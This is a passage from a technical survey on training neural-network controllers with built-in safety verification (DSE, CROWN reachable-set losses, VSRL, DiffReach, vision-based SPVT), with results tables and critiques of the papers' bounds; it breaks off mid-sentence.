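Yang and Chaudhuri compared DSE with DIFFAI+, their extension of the DIFFAI method from *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018). DIFFAI trains a network to withstand small changes to its input but cannot handle general branches, so DIFFAI+ follows both branches and joins the results into the smallest box that contains them. In the example, the joined range of z is [−10, 15]. Small changes to the network do not change this range, so the safety loss has zero gradient and DIFFAI+ learns nothing from it.

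### Volume is not probability

The 25% in the example is a share of an interval, and the real program may take the safe branch much more or less often. A network could output 1.5 for nearly every x and still have the range [−2, 2], and the program would then almost always take the safe branch. The interval may also be wider than the true range of outputs. If the true outputs lie between −1 and 0.5, the program never takes the safe branch.

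Boxes also don't record how variables are related, so impossible paths can receive weight. Suppose x is between −5 and 5 and the program sets y = x, then tests whether y ≤ 0 and later whether x ≤ 0. Both tests always give the same result, so only two paths are possible. But cutting y's interval at the first test leaves x in [−5, 5], so DSE gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, and half of the total probability falls on impossible paths. C# is therefore a training signal and not an estimate of failure probability, even if the starting states are uniformly distributed.

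An interval that is too wide can still help training. In one of Yang and Chaudhuri's small test programs, the network only affects which branch the program takes. Before training, the network's output was at most 1 for every input, so the program always took the unsafe branch. The true probability of the safe branch was zero, and a small change in the weights would generally have left it at zero, so this probability gave training no direction to follow. After training with DSE, the program always took the safe branch, so the computed interval must have extended above 1 even though the network's initial outputs did not.

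### Thermostat, aircraft, racetrack and cart-pole

The main experiments used four control tasks:

- A thermostat must keep a room that starts at 60 to 64 degrees between 55 and 83 degrees for 20 steps. One network acts while the heater is off and another while it is on.
- An aircraft must avoid another over 15 steps. Its network chooses between cruising, turning left, flying straight and turning right.
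- Two vehicles on a racetrack start from the same place and must avoid the walls and each other for 20 steps, each with its own network.
- A cart balancing a pole must keep its position within 0.1 of the centre for 10 steps, under a linear approximation of the physics.

The networks are small, with 4,933 parameters for the thermostat, 8,836 for the aircraft and 4,547 for the racetrack. The training examples for the thermostat and the aircraft came from hand-written programs that provably met the safety rule. The racetrack examples came from a path planner that avoided walls but ignored the other vehicle, so adding more of them could not teach the networks to keep the vehicles apart. The cart-pole examples came from an expert controller.

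After training, Yang and Chaudhuri cut the starting region into 10,000 boxes (160,000 for the cart-pole) and passed every box through the program, this time without sampling. The provably safe portion is the fraction of the resulting box paths that are safe throughout. If starting states are uniformly distributed, a portion of 0.99 means that at most about 1% of runs fail within the horizon. This bound is approximate because a box that splits at a branch may count more than once.

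| Task | Training examples | Provably safe, DSE | Provably safe, DIFFAI+ | Test data loss, DSE | Test data loss, DIFFAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 200 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Thermostat | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Aircraft | 150 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Aircraft | 7,500 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Racetrack | 200 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Racetrack | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

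DSE was far safer on all three tasks and imitated the examples about equally well on new data. Its weakest result was on the racetrack with 200 examples, which contradicts Yang and Chaudhuri's statement that DSE reaches 0.8 even with so little data. Training without a safety loss reached about 0.95 on the thermostat with 10,000 examples, though the worst result was 0.74. It did not produce safe programs for the other tasks. With more data, the racetrack vehicles learned to avoid the walls but not each other.

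The safety loss can also outweigh unsafe training examples. When 45% of the thermostat data was unsafe, DSE still reached 0.99 with 200 examples, while DIFFAI+ and training on the data alone both reached 0.20. When 49% of the aircraft data was unsafe, DSE reached 1.00 and the others reached at most 0.32.

Training with DSE took less than an hour for the thermostat, less than 90 minutes for the aircraft and about 13 hours for the racetrack. DIFFAI+ took more than 90 minutes, 2 hours and 17 hours respectively. DIFFAI+ also had the advantage of finer boxes, since it split the starting region into 100 boxes during training, while DSE used one.

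The provably safe portion can understate how safe a controller is, as cart-pole shows. In a version where the pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright, the portion was 0.78 for DSE, 0.62 for DIFFAI+ and 0.67 for training on the data alone, yet all 100 random test runs were safe for each method. At 95% confidence, that puts the share of unsafe starting states below about 3%, so most of the 22% to 38% that the check could not prove safe is due to loose bounds. DSE trains against interval bounds and the check also uses them, so part of DSE's lead here is probably because its network is easier to verify rather than safer. In the main version of the task, where the rule concerns the cart's position, more of DSE's sampled runs were safe than the other methods', and the same was true for the thermostat, the aircraft and the distance between the racetrack vehicles.

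Yang and Chaudhuri tested the method on five smaller programs, using larger networks trained only on the safety loss. The networks had about 33,000, half a million and two million parameters. A pass over the training data took 0.09 seconds with the smallest network and 0.11 seconds with the largest. DIFFAI+ matched DSE on the one program where improving a single branch was enough. On the other four, it scored zero in almost every case. The one exception was a score of 0.58, which Yang and Chaudhuri attribute to lucky initial weights. DSE scored 1.0 on two of these four programs and between 0.70 and 0.97 on the other two.

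### Missing a rare path

On one of the programs where DSE fell short, training converged with an estimated C# of zero, but the provably safe portion was only 0.70 to 0.78. A very small part of the network's output interval still led to the unsafe branch, and none of the sampled paths took that branch.

With 50 samples, a path with probability 1% goes unseen 61% of the time. The exact gradient does not shrink as the path becomes rarer. In the worked example, shifting the interval for y upwards lowers C# at a rate of 3.5 per unit, whether the unsafe path has a probability of 75% or 1%. At 75%, three samples in four contribute a rate of about 4.7 each, on average, while at 1%, one sample in a hundred contributes 350 and the others contribute nothing. When the unsafe path is rare, most updates therefore contain no safety gradient, and an occasional one contains a very large one. Yang and Chaudhuri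 did not use standard methods for reducing this variance, but they suggest adding them.

### When finer boxes stop the learning

Cutting boxes into smaller ones makes bounds tighter, but in DSE it can make training worse. If the network's output on a smaller box of inputs lies in [−1, 0], the whole box takes the unsafe branch, whose probability is then exactly 1. If a small change in the weights moves the interval to, say, [−0.9, 0.1], the probability is still 1. Because z = x + 10 doesn't depend on the network either, both parts of the gradient are zero, so training can't lower the loss even though it is high.

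Yang and Chaudhuri ran into this when they narrowed the thermostat's starting range from 60–64 degrees to 60–60.1. With 200 examples, DSE, DIFFAI+ and training on the data alone all ended with a provably safe portion of 0.33. With 10,000 examples all three reached 1, so the safety loss made no visible difference in either case. (The paper's table for an aircraft network with convolutional layers repeats these numbers digit for digit, which is probably a copying error.)

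A long program can cause the same trouble without any cutting at the start, because each branch makes the box smaller. When Yang and Chaudhuri doubled the thermostat's loop to 40 steps, DSE's portion with 200 examples fell to 0.36. In some training runs the box got stuck on a single, very unsafe path, and the average safety loss at the end of training was 396. With 10,000 examples, the data brought the networks close enough to safe behaviour for DSE to reach 0.99, compared with 0.67 for training on the data alone. DSE still reached 0.99 when they added a third branch to each step of the original 20-step loop.

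Yang and Chaudhuri left the question of how to balance precision and ease of learning to future work. This trade-off is less of a problem for smooth systems. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verifying controllers, describes training on a collection of boxes and replacing boxes with smaller ones as training proceeds. If the bound depends on the weights through formulas rather than through a choice of branch, a smaller box gives a tighter bound that still has a gradient.

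### Later work on branches and precision

A dissertation, *Learning-Directed Systems with Safety and Robustness Certificates* (2025), presents DSE as the first of three methods that include verification in training. DSE needs the code of the environment, whereas the second method, CAROL, learns a model of it. The third, *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), trains a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over a network. The controller is trained to obey rules such as "after long delays, do not increase the amount of data in transit". C3 bounds the controller's output with an interval and adds to the reward the share of that interval that obeys the rule. If the bounds allow a change between −3 and 1, the part from −3 to 0 obeys the rule, so the share is 0.75.

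Each rule concerns one decision, so this approach has no paths to sample. The learning algorithm does not need the gradient of the bound. The approach replaces the adjustable multiplier with a weight set by hand, 0.25 in the best version. Training split the input region into 5 boxes, and the final check split it into 50. After long delays, the controller provably obeyed the rule on 54% to 69% of these 50 boxes, compared with 24% to 44% for Orca, the controller it was built on. The project is now called *Canopy*.

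Yang and Chaudhuri also hoped for more precise shapes than boxes, such as zonotopes. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some of the noise terms can only be −1 or 1, so that one set can describe several separate pieces. It trains a controller to keep a simple moving object inside a region with dents, which neither a box nor an ordinary zonotope can represent exactly. The network has one hidden layer of three units, which makes it far smaller than the thermostat's, with its 4,933 parameters. Training failed to reach a safe solution when the learning rate was too high or the optimiser too basic.

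Several projects in 2026 dealt with the gradient between branches. *DeGAS* (Randone, Doz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the volume of a box with probability under a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves) that describes the program's variables. If x has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the branch x < θ has probability Φ(θ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability changes smoothly with θ and requires no sampling. A Gaussian has some probability on both sides of any threshold, so the gradient between branches never disappears completely as it does in DSE, though it can become tiny. Where a variable has one exact value, the method adds a little Gaussian noise.

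On thirteen test programs, DeGAS was about as accurate and fast as standard sampling methods. Its path probabilities are approximations, not bounds, because after each branch it replaces the true distribution with Gaussians that have the same mean and variance. It also accepts only programs that have no loops and whose formulas are linear or multiply two variables. A program containing a neural controller would need every step written out and every ReLU expressed as another branch.

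*Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program* (2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps only the gradient along the path the program took. This gradient is exact and has no smoothing to tune, but it corresponds to DSE's E[∇U] alone, which is zero in the worked example. *Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (2026) also considers branches the program nearly took. It reruns the program once for each combination of branches within a set tolerance and returns a gradient for each run. In the worked example, it would show an optimiser that a safe branch is nearby, but the gradient with respect to the network's weights would still be zero on both branches.

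ReachECO repairs a controller one cell at a time and uses no gradient. It cuts each box along the borders between the controller's cells and follows every piece, so it cannot miss a rare path the way sampling can. The repair searches over actions directly, so it also works when a piece lies entirely on one path. Kresse and colleagues object to repairing controllers by further training because it may introduce new failures elsewhere and is not guaranteed to finish. Their alternative needs controllers made of lookup tables, which they train with gradient descent and then convert exactly into a logic circuit. The ordinary networks in DSE's experiments do not allow this.

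## Unicycle and quadrotor: penalising over-approximated reachable sets

DSE has to handle branches, where a small change in the weights can leave every box unchanged. The equations of motion of a vehicle or drone usually have no abrupt branches, so a small change in the controller's weights moves the ends of each box slightly, and training can use the gradient of the boxes. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, recompute bounds on the reachable set at every update and train the controller on those bounds alone, without a reward or example data. "Relaxed" verification means fast bounds that are sound but may be loose.

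### Gradients by trial and by chain rule

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, had already trained controllers on reachable sets, but they could not differentiate their verifier. They changed the weights θ by a small perturbation p in both directions, computed a reachable set for each, and used

gradient ≈ (d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)) / 2p.

Here d is the squared distance between the reachable set and the unsafe region or, if the two overlap, minus the size of the overlap. Training a neural controller for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two variables, took about 55 updates of 86 seconds each. With tighter bounds it took about 40 updates of 115 seconds each, so the total was a little over 75 minutes either way. Wang and colleagues warn that for a controller whose output changes steeply, the bounds can be so loose that the perturbation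 has no effect on the reachable set, and learning stops.

Two reachable sets give the slope in only one direction. The unicycle controller described below has 1,170 weights, so perturbing each one would take 2,340 reachable sets per update. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through a computation, gives the slopes for all the weights at once, typically with a few times the computation needed for one reachable set. It requires bounds built from differentiable operations, which CROWN provides.

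### One step through controller and dynamics

Chaudhury and colleagues treat the controller and one step of the dynamics as a single function of the state, f(x, π(x)). CROWN bounds that function as a whole, including the sines and cosines in the dynamics. The resulting box becomes the input for the next step.

A one-variable example shows why it helps to bound the controller and the dynamics together. Suppose x' = x + u, the controller is u = −kx, and x starts between 1 and 2. With k = 0.5, the next state is 0.5x, which lies in [0.5, 1]. CROWN finds this range exactly because everything is linear. The interval rules first bound u by [−1, −0.5], then add it to x to get [0, 1.5]. If k rises to 0.6, the true range narrows to [0.4, 0.8], but the interval result widens to [−0.2, 1.4]. Penalising the width would therefore strengthen the feedback with CROWN but weaken it with intervals.

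Suppose an obstacle lies between 0.9 and 1.9. With k = 0.5, the box [0.5, 1] overlaps it by 0.1. With k = 0.51, the upper end of the box falls to 0.98 and the overlap to 0.08. The gradient of the overlap is −2 per unit of k, so training raises k. In the real system, training uses the chain rule to compute such gradients back through many steps and for all the weights.

### Four terms in the loss

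Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of the box at step t, and let g be the centre of a goal or an obstacle. The loss is a weighted sum of these terms:

- **Overlap:** Σ_t Π_i max(min(u_i, g_i + 0.5) − max(l_i, g_i − 0.5), 0). This is the volume that the box shares with a square or cube of side 1 around g, counting only the position variables.
- **Distance to goal:** Σ_t ‖(u + l)/2 − g‖, the distance from the centre of the box to the centre of the goal.
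- **Volume:** Σ_t Π_i (u_i − l_i), the product of the box's widths.
- **Invariance:** Σ_t ‖u_next − u‖ + ‖l_next − l‖, the change in the box from one step to the next, counted only from a chosen step onwards.

Training minimises the loss, so overlap with an obstacle needs a positive weight and overlap with the goal a negative one. For the main unicycle experiment, the paper gives weights of −15 for obstacles and 20 for the goal, which would reward collisions. The signs are probably a misprint, because another of its experiments uses −15 for the goal.

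The volume term also has a weakness, because it ignores the shape of the box. A box 0.01 wide and 10 long has the same area as a square with sides of about 0.32, but the long box is much more likely to hit something.

### Why overlap is not a probability

The overlap grows as the box extends further into an obstacle, so it is a reasonable measure of danger to train against. But the overlap is a volume, and its sum over many steps can exceed 1. Dividing the overlap by the volume of the box gives a probability only under strong assumptions. In the example with k = 0.5, the overlap is 0.1 and the box is 0.5 long, so the ratio is 20%. This is the correct collision probability if x starts uniformly between 1 and 2. If x starts near 1 more often, with density 2(2 − x), the probability is only 4%, although the reachable set and the overlap are the same.

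A reachable set shows which states are possible, but not how often each occurs. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) treats computing this set as estimating the support of the final state's distribution, roughly the smallest region that holds all the probability. Calculating the probability of being in an obstacle at step t requires the density of states within that region. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives such a density from the distributions of the starting state and the noise. Integrating it over the obstacle gives the probability for that step.

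Computing the failure probability over a whole horizon requires the joint distribution of the states at all steps, which *PCA-DDReach* (2025) calls the trajectory distribution. Adding up the probabilities for separate steps would count a run once for each step it spent inside an obstacle.

For one of their losses, Wang and colleagues treat the last reachable set as a uniform distribution. But nonlinear dynamics rarely preserve a uniform distribution, and a loose box includes states that no run can reach. If the overlap with obstacles is zero at every step, no run from the starting region is in an obstacle at any of those steps, and this holds without any assumption about how the states are distributed.

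### The unicycle

The unicycle is a simple model of a wheeled vehicle, with a position (x, y) and a heading φ. At each step, the controller chooses a forward speed v and a turn ω:

x' = x + v·cos φ, y' = y + v·sin φ, φ' = φ + ω.

The vehicle starts near (0, 1), with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each variable, and must reach (7, 7) while avoiding obstacles centred at (2, 4) and (8, 2). Chaudhury and colleagues first tried training a neural controller with numerical gradients. It was sensitive to its starting state and performed poorly, though it was trained with a slightly different loss from the one used with CROWN.

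Next they used CROWN to train an affine controller with only eight adjustable numbers, whose actions are linear functions of the state plus constants. The vehicle reached the goal and drove past it. The sampled runs avoided both obstacles, but the bounds overlapped one and so did not prove that the controller was safe. After 20,000 training epochs, a network with hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 units reached the goal in 24 steps, and neither the sampled runs nor the bounds touched an obstacle.

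Steering around the obstacles is not very difficult in this task. If the obstacles are squares of side 1, as in the overlap formula, a straight line from start to goal clears the nearer one by about 0.27. The experiment mainly tests whether the bounds stay narrow enough to fit through the same gap. The bounds cover the vehicle's position only at the end of each step, not along the path in between.

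Numerical gradients did work on the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two variables, but training took 187.6 seconds, about four times as long as the 44.5 seconds with CROWN. Wang and colleagues' own training took over an hour, so the 187.6 seconds presumably comes from a faster implementation or computer. The difference was more important on the unicycle, where only the CROWN gradients produced a good controller.

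For another start and goal, Chaudhury and colleagues varied the weight of the volume term. A controller trained with a weight of 4 and one trained with 0.05 drove almost identically in sampled runs, but CROWN's bounds were much tighter around the first. The larger weight therefore reduced the estimated set without noticeably changing the real one. This lets a fast verifier prove more about the vehicle, though it doesn't make the vehicle safer. Without this training, getting similarly tight bounds would require splitting or another computationally intensive method, which may be too slow if the vehicle has to repeat the check while driving because its obstacles or goal have changed.

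### Staying near the goal

A controller that is safe for 24 steps may still collide with something on the 25th. The invariance term favours controllers whose boxes stop moving, and a separate check tests whether the box at one step contains the box at the next. If it does, every state in the first box leads to a state in the same box, so the vehicle never leaves it.

This worked for a unicycle with a larger starting region, one unit wide in each direction and 30 degrees wide in heading. With an invariance weight of 100, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22. The box at step 22 runs from 8.4 to 13.9 in x and from −0.55 to 0.46 in y. The goal, a square of side 1 around (12, 0), is much smaller, so this guarantees only that the vehicle stays near the goal.

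The check is necessary because a small invariance loss does not imply containment. A box that drifts by a thousandth of a unit per step has a very small loss but eventually leaves its original position.

### The six-dimensional quadrotor

The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has three position and three velocity variables in this experiment. Its controller sets the acceleration in each direction, and the model adds drag and a weak coupling between directions. The model is simpler than a real quadrotor, which has to tilt to accelerate sideways.

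For this task Chaudhury and colleagues added penalties that act before the box reaches an obstacle. The overlap has no gradient while the box and the obstacle are apart. They therefore find the point of the box nearest to the obstacle's centre and call its distance d. For an obstacle of radius r, they penalise

max(r − d, 0)² and max(r + 1 − d, 0)².

The second expression becomes positive when the box is still one unit away. If a loose box grows to contain the obstacle's centre, d is zero and neither expression has a gradient, but the volume term can still shrink the box.

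The network had hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 units and trained for 3,000 epochs. The starting positions filled a cube of side 1, with velocities up to 0.5 in either direction. From there, the bounds avoided both obstacles over all 20 steps (eight seconds), and the sampled runs moved to the goal. This shows that the approach works with six variables, but Chaudhury and colleagues report no other method on this task, so there is no measure of its advantage. They did not train for invariance here, so the proof covers only those 20 steps.

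### Verifying longer horizons

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) try to verify as many steps as possible while still earning a high reward. Their method, VSRL, combines the reward with a penalty for unsafe states in simulated runs and a penalty on the reachability bounds. It assumes the dynamics are a ReLU network, so one verifier can handle both the controller and the system.

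Training on a long horizon from the start is difficult, so VSRL uses a curriculum that begins with a few steps and gradually adds more. A change that makes a late step safe can make an earlier one unsafe again. To prevent this, VSRL stores at every stage the states that violated or nearly violated a safety constraint, and continues to train on them.

VSRL also reuses earlier verification results. To bound the state at step 20, it can start from the box already computed for step 15 and propagate it through the last five steps. Backpropagation covers only those five steps, so memory use does not grow with the horizon. The gradient omits the effect of the weights on the box at step 15, but the same controller acts at every step, and Wu and colleagues found that tightening the bounds over the last steps also tightens them over the whole horizon. For lane following over 20 steps, 20 training epochs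 on one region took 24.8 seconds with reuse and 185.5 seconds without it. For the 3D quadrotor over eight steps, the times were 49.9 and 403.6 seconds.

Finally, VSRL trains separate controllers for parts of the starting region:

1. Verify the trained controller on cells that cover the whole starting region.
2. Group the cells that fail by the constraint they may violate, such as a particular obstacle.
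3. Fine-tune a copy of the controller for each group and verify it there.
4. Store each verified cell with its controller, and repeat for the cells that still fail.

At run time, the robot looks up its starting state and uses the controller stored for that state. Wu and colleagues compared VSRL with six other methods for safe reinforcement learning: PPO-Lag (Lagrangian PPO), PPO-PID, CAP, MBPPO, CBF-RL and RESPO.

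| Task | State variables | Steps verified, VSRL | Steps verified, best baseline | Region verified with one VSRL controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 100% |
| Vehicle among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 99.0% |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 97.6% |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 96.9% |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 74.7% |

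The number of verified steps is a strict measure because a step counts only if the verifier proves safety from every starting state. In lane following, RESPO scored only 7 steps, although it was verified for 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting region. VSRL's single controllers would also score below 50 steps on the vehicle and 2D quadrotor tasks, but the baselines did worse there. On the vehicle task, a single VSRL controller was verified for 50 steps from 99.0% of the region, compared with 82.6% for MBPPO and 73.3% for CAP. The gap is wider for the 2D quadrotor with fixed obstacles, where three of the baselines could not be verified for 50 steps from any part of the region.

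These horizons are short in real time. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps take one second and 15 take 0.3 seconds. The result for the 3D quadrotor is still informative because a drone with its motors off would fall about 44 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, and the lowest starting positions are only 5 centimetres above the obstacle that represents the ground.

For full episodes of 500 steps, the evidence comes from samples. Wu and colleagues drew ten million starting states per task, and VSRL failed from none of them. If the draws were independent, the unsafe share of starting states is below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. On the 3D quadrotor, the safest baseline failed from nearly 12% of the sampled states. Both kinds of evidence apply to the learned dynamics, which for the 3D quadrotor are a network with two layers of 16 units. The guarantee doesn't cover any difference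 between that network and a real drone.

VSRL's reward was close to or better than the baselines' on most tasks. The exception was lane following, where VSRL earned 214 and RESPO earned 383. RESPO was safe in more than 99.9% of samples there, so VSRL gave up a lot of reward for the last 0.1% and the proof of safety.

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) works backwards along a planned path to find sets of states from which suitable actions lead safely into the next set, and uses these sets to guide the controller's training. The sets depend on the dynamics and the permitted actions but not on the network's weights, so they can be computed once, before training. The forward method has to recompute its sets during training, but it measures what the current network would do.

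### DiffReach: many reachable sets at once

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, made the forward computation fast enough to run during planning as well as training. Their program, DiffReach, handles systems that move in discrete steps and systems that obey differential equations in continuous time. It represents the state as

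x = c + A·z + I,

where c is a centre, z holds the uncertain starting offsets, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and I is a box that covers the remaining error. This form, a linear Taylor model, works much like a zonotope and keeps the links between variables that a box loses.

In continuous time, CROWN first bounds the controller's output at each control step, using the same slope for the upper and lower bounds so that the result has the form above. DiffReach then holds the action fixed and follows the differential equation over short intervals. It approximates the motion by repeatedly integrating the equation and proposes an error box I. If integrating once more gives an error that fits inside I, this proves that the box covers the true motion. Otherwise, DiffReach enlarges I and tries again.

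All these operations use arrays of fixed size, so a graphics processor can compute many reachable sets in parallel. On a randomly initialised network with 128 starting boxes and ten steps, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as a CROWN implementation that bounded all the steps jointly, and its bounds were only slightly looser. For a quadrotor in continuous time, DiffReach was slightly slower than immrax, an interval-based tool, but its bounds were much tighter, and up to 95% of immrax's results were infinite.

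Shen and Chou also tested larger systems, using 100,000 sampled runs to estimate the true reachable set. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, DiffReach computed 100 steps in 0.20 seconds, while sampling took 2.2 seconds. DiffReach's bounds on position were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled range. Sampling can only underestimate the true range, so the true ratio is somewhat smaller.

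A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder to bound. The bounds on its tip position were 1.8 and 2.0 times as wide as the sampled range in the two directions. Cutting the starting region into 512 parts reduced these ratios to 1.5 and 1.4 but raised the computation time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds. The comparison with the 72-variable swarm suggests that a system's structure affects how loose the bounds are more than its number of variables does.

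### Training and planning with DiffReach

During training, Shen and Chou add this penalty to the ordinary loss:

log(1 + sum of the box widths over all variables and steps).

The sum stays large if the box is long in any direction, unlike a product of widths. The logarithm keeps very wide boxes from dominating the gradient. The horizon grows during training, as in VSRL. Training also shrinks the initial uncertainty from a large value to its intended size.

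The penalty measures uncertainty and has no term for obstacles. Shen and Chou apply it to controllers and to networks that predict how a system moves. Training could lower the penalty by making a prediction network understate how far disturbances spread, and only the prediction error counteracts this. Shen and Chou measured how loose the bounds were by comparing them with states sampled from the true dynamics. After training with the penalty, the bounds were much closer to the sampled ranges than after ordinary training, and prediction and tracking were only slightly worse. The guarantee still applies only to the learned model, and Shen and Chou suggest adding a measured margin for the model's errors. On quadrotor runs up to five times as long, many of the continuous-time bounds became infinite.

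The robot accounts for obstacles when it plans. The planner samples many action sequences, computes reachable sets for each, and penalises sequences whose sets are unsafe or too large. It can then improve the best sequence using the gradient of the reachable set with respect to the actions. Here the estimate affects the robot's next actions but doesn't change the network's weights.

Shen and Chou tested the planner on the quadrotor and on a task in which a cylinder pushes a T-shaped object to a target. With small disturbances, it succeeded about as often as a baseline planner that ignored reachable sets. With large ones, it succeeded more often than the baseline planner did with ordinarily trained networks, especially on the quadrotor. In one of the baseline planner's failures, the cylinder came too close to the object, touched it by accident and could not recover. The reachability-aware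 planner also ran on a real Kuka robot arm, replanning about ten times a second, or five with the gradient step, but Shen and Chou report no success rate for the real arm.

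## Controllers that steer by camera: verified safety for a sampled share of starting states

Controllers trained with VSRL receive the state directly, as a short list of numbers. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of training to controllers that receive only camera images. Their method, SPVT, samples starting states at random from a region instead of trying to prove that every state in it is safe. It verifies each sampled state separately and uses the share that pass to compute a lower bound on the probability of safety. They call the guarantee semi-probabilistic because only the starting states are sampled, while the check on each one covers every image that a model of the camera can produce.

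### A generator in place of the camera

Set propagation needs a formula for every part of the loop, and there is none for a camera looking at a street. Putting a box around the pixel values does not help. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change in camera angle can change every pixel. A box wide enough to contain the new image would also contain a vast number of images that no camera would take.

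*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaced the camera with a generator, a network trained to produce the image for a given state. It proved that, with the generator supplying the images, a controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states.

Ma and colleagues use the same idea. Their generator g(s, z) takes the state s and extra numbers z, called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as lighting or road texture. In the taxiing and driving tasks, z consists of ten numbers between −1 and 1, and the image has 8 × 16 grey pixels. The aircraft's state has two variables, so its verifier starts from 12 inputs instead of 128 pixels.

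To check one starting state, the method computes reachable sets step by step, as in the previous section, but places the generator before the controller. At each step it bounds the images that g(s, z) can produce for any z in its range, then widens these bounds by ε to allow for the generator's error. The starting state passes if no box up to step K contains an unsafe state.

Suppose a car is 0.4 metres from the centre of its lane, and each action u changes this distance d to d + 0.5u. If u lies between −0.3 and −0.1 for every possible image, the next d lies between 0.25 and 0.35. The second step must cover every possible image from every distance in that range, so the boxes can grow even though the first one was a single point. Because z may take a new value at each step, the check also covers lighting that changes during the run.

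### What the guarantee assumes about the generator

Let h(s, ω) be the real image in state s under conditions ω, such as the weather. Ma and colleagues assume that for every s and ω there is some z with

‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

The generator must be able to produce an image within ε of every real image, but it doesn't have to reproduce how likely each condition is. The proof is then a short induction. If the real state is in the computed box, the real image is within ε of a generated one, so the action is in the computed range and the next state is in the next box.

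A single camera image that the generator can't reproduce is enough to invalidate the safety argument. For example, if low sun causes glare that the generator can't reproduce, the controller receives an image outside the computed bounds, and its action could be anything. Verifying more starting states would not reveal the problem, because every check uses the same generator.

To test the assumption, Ma and colleagues took real images from a test set and searched for the z that reproduced each one most closely. The average squared error per pixel fell quickly as they raised the number of latent variables from 2 towards 64. This may overstate the error, because the search can miss the best z. But the assumption concerns the largest error over all states and conditions, and an average is a poor guide to that. For example, the average over 1,000 images would be 0.001 if 999 were reproduced perfectly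 and one had an error of 1.

Even if every generated image had a mean squared error of only 0.001, its Euclidean distance from the real image over 128 pixels would be about 0.36. The verifier would then have to allow for a range of changes, including any single pixel changing by 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. The conference paper gives no value of ε for its experiments. Unless ε is large enough to cover the worst real image, the result holds only for the generated images.

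Another doubt is that the training images leave out the states closest to failure. The simulator's lane-following images cover distances of up to 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane, but the safety limit is 1 metre. For the aircraft, the images reach 10 metres and the limit is 12.5. A box can therefore count as safe while including states for which the generator had no training images.

### From passing samples to a probability

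Let N be the number of starting states drawn independently from the distribution D that the system will face, and |V| the number that pass. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a run from a new starting state is safe for K steps is at least

|V|/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000 samples and δ = 0.05. The margin is then √(3.689/4,000) ≈ 0.030, so the guaranteed probability is about 0.97 if all 2,000 samples pass verification and about 0.92 if 1,900 pass. Certifying a probability of 0.999 requires a margin of 0.001, which takes about 1.8 million samples, all of which must pass.

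This is Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin is the same whether half the samples pass or all of them do. When all N samples pass, the direct calculation used earlier for test runs without a failure gives a much tighter bound. At 95% confidence, the probability of failing is below roughly 3/N.

| Bound at 95% confidence | Guarantee if 2,000 of 2,000 pass | Passing samples needed for 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
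| Hoeffding, two-sided (used by Ma and colleagues) | 0.970 | 1,844,000 |
| Hoeffding, one-sided | 0.973 | 1,498,000 |
| Direct calculation | 0.9985 | 2,995 |

With the binomial distribution, the direct calculation also extends to samples with some failures. If 20 of the 2,000 fail, it guarantees about 0.985, while the two-sided inequality guarantees 0.96. The experiments could therefore support much stronger statements with no extra verification. The advantage of the two-sided margin is that it holds for all horizons K at once (by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality), so a reader can pick any horizon from a curve of bounds without lowering the confidence level.

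All these bounds require a controller that was fixed before the samples were drawn. They also count a starting state as unsafe if it fails verification, although the cause may be a loose bound. They average over starting states, so a guarantee of 0.97 allows for a corner of the starting region, with 3% of the probability, from which the car always leaves its lane. MOSAIC's bound instead holds for each starting state and averages over random faults.

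### Training for more passing starts

SPVT begins with a controller that already works well in tests. For taxiing and driving, Ma and colleagues trained this first controller to imitate a conventional one. For a drone, they used PPO. They then trained it further on

λ₁ · L_perf + λ₂ · L_safety,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first loss, L_perf, is there to preserve the original controller's performance. In the taxiing and driving tasks it is the squared difference between the network's actions and recorded correct actions, and for the drone it is the ordinary PPO objective.

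The safety loss uses a score σ, such as the distance from the centre of the lane, with negative values on one side. The verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on σ over K steps, and the loss for one starting state is

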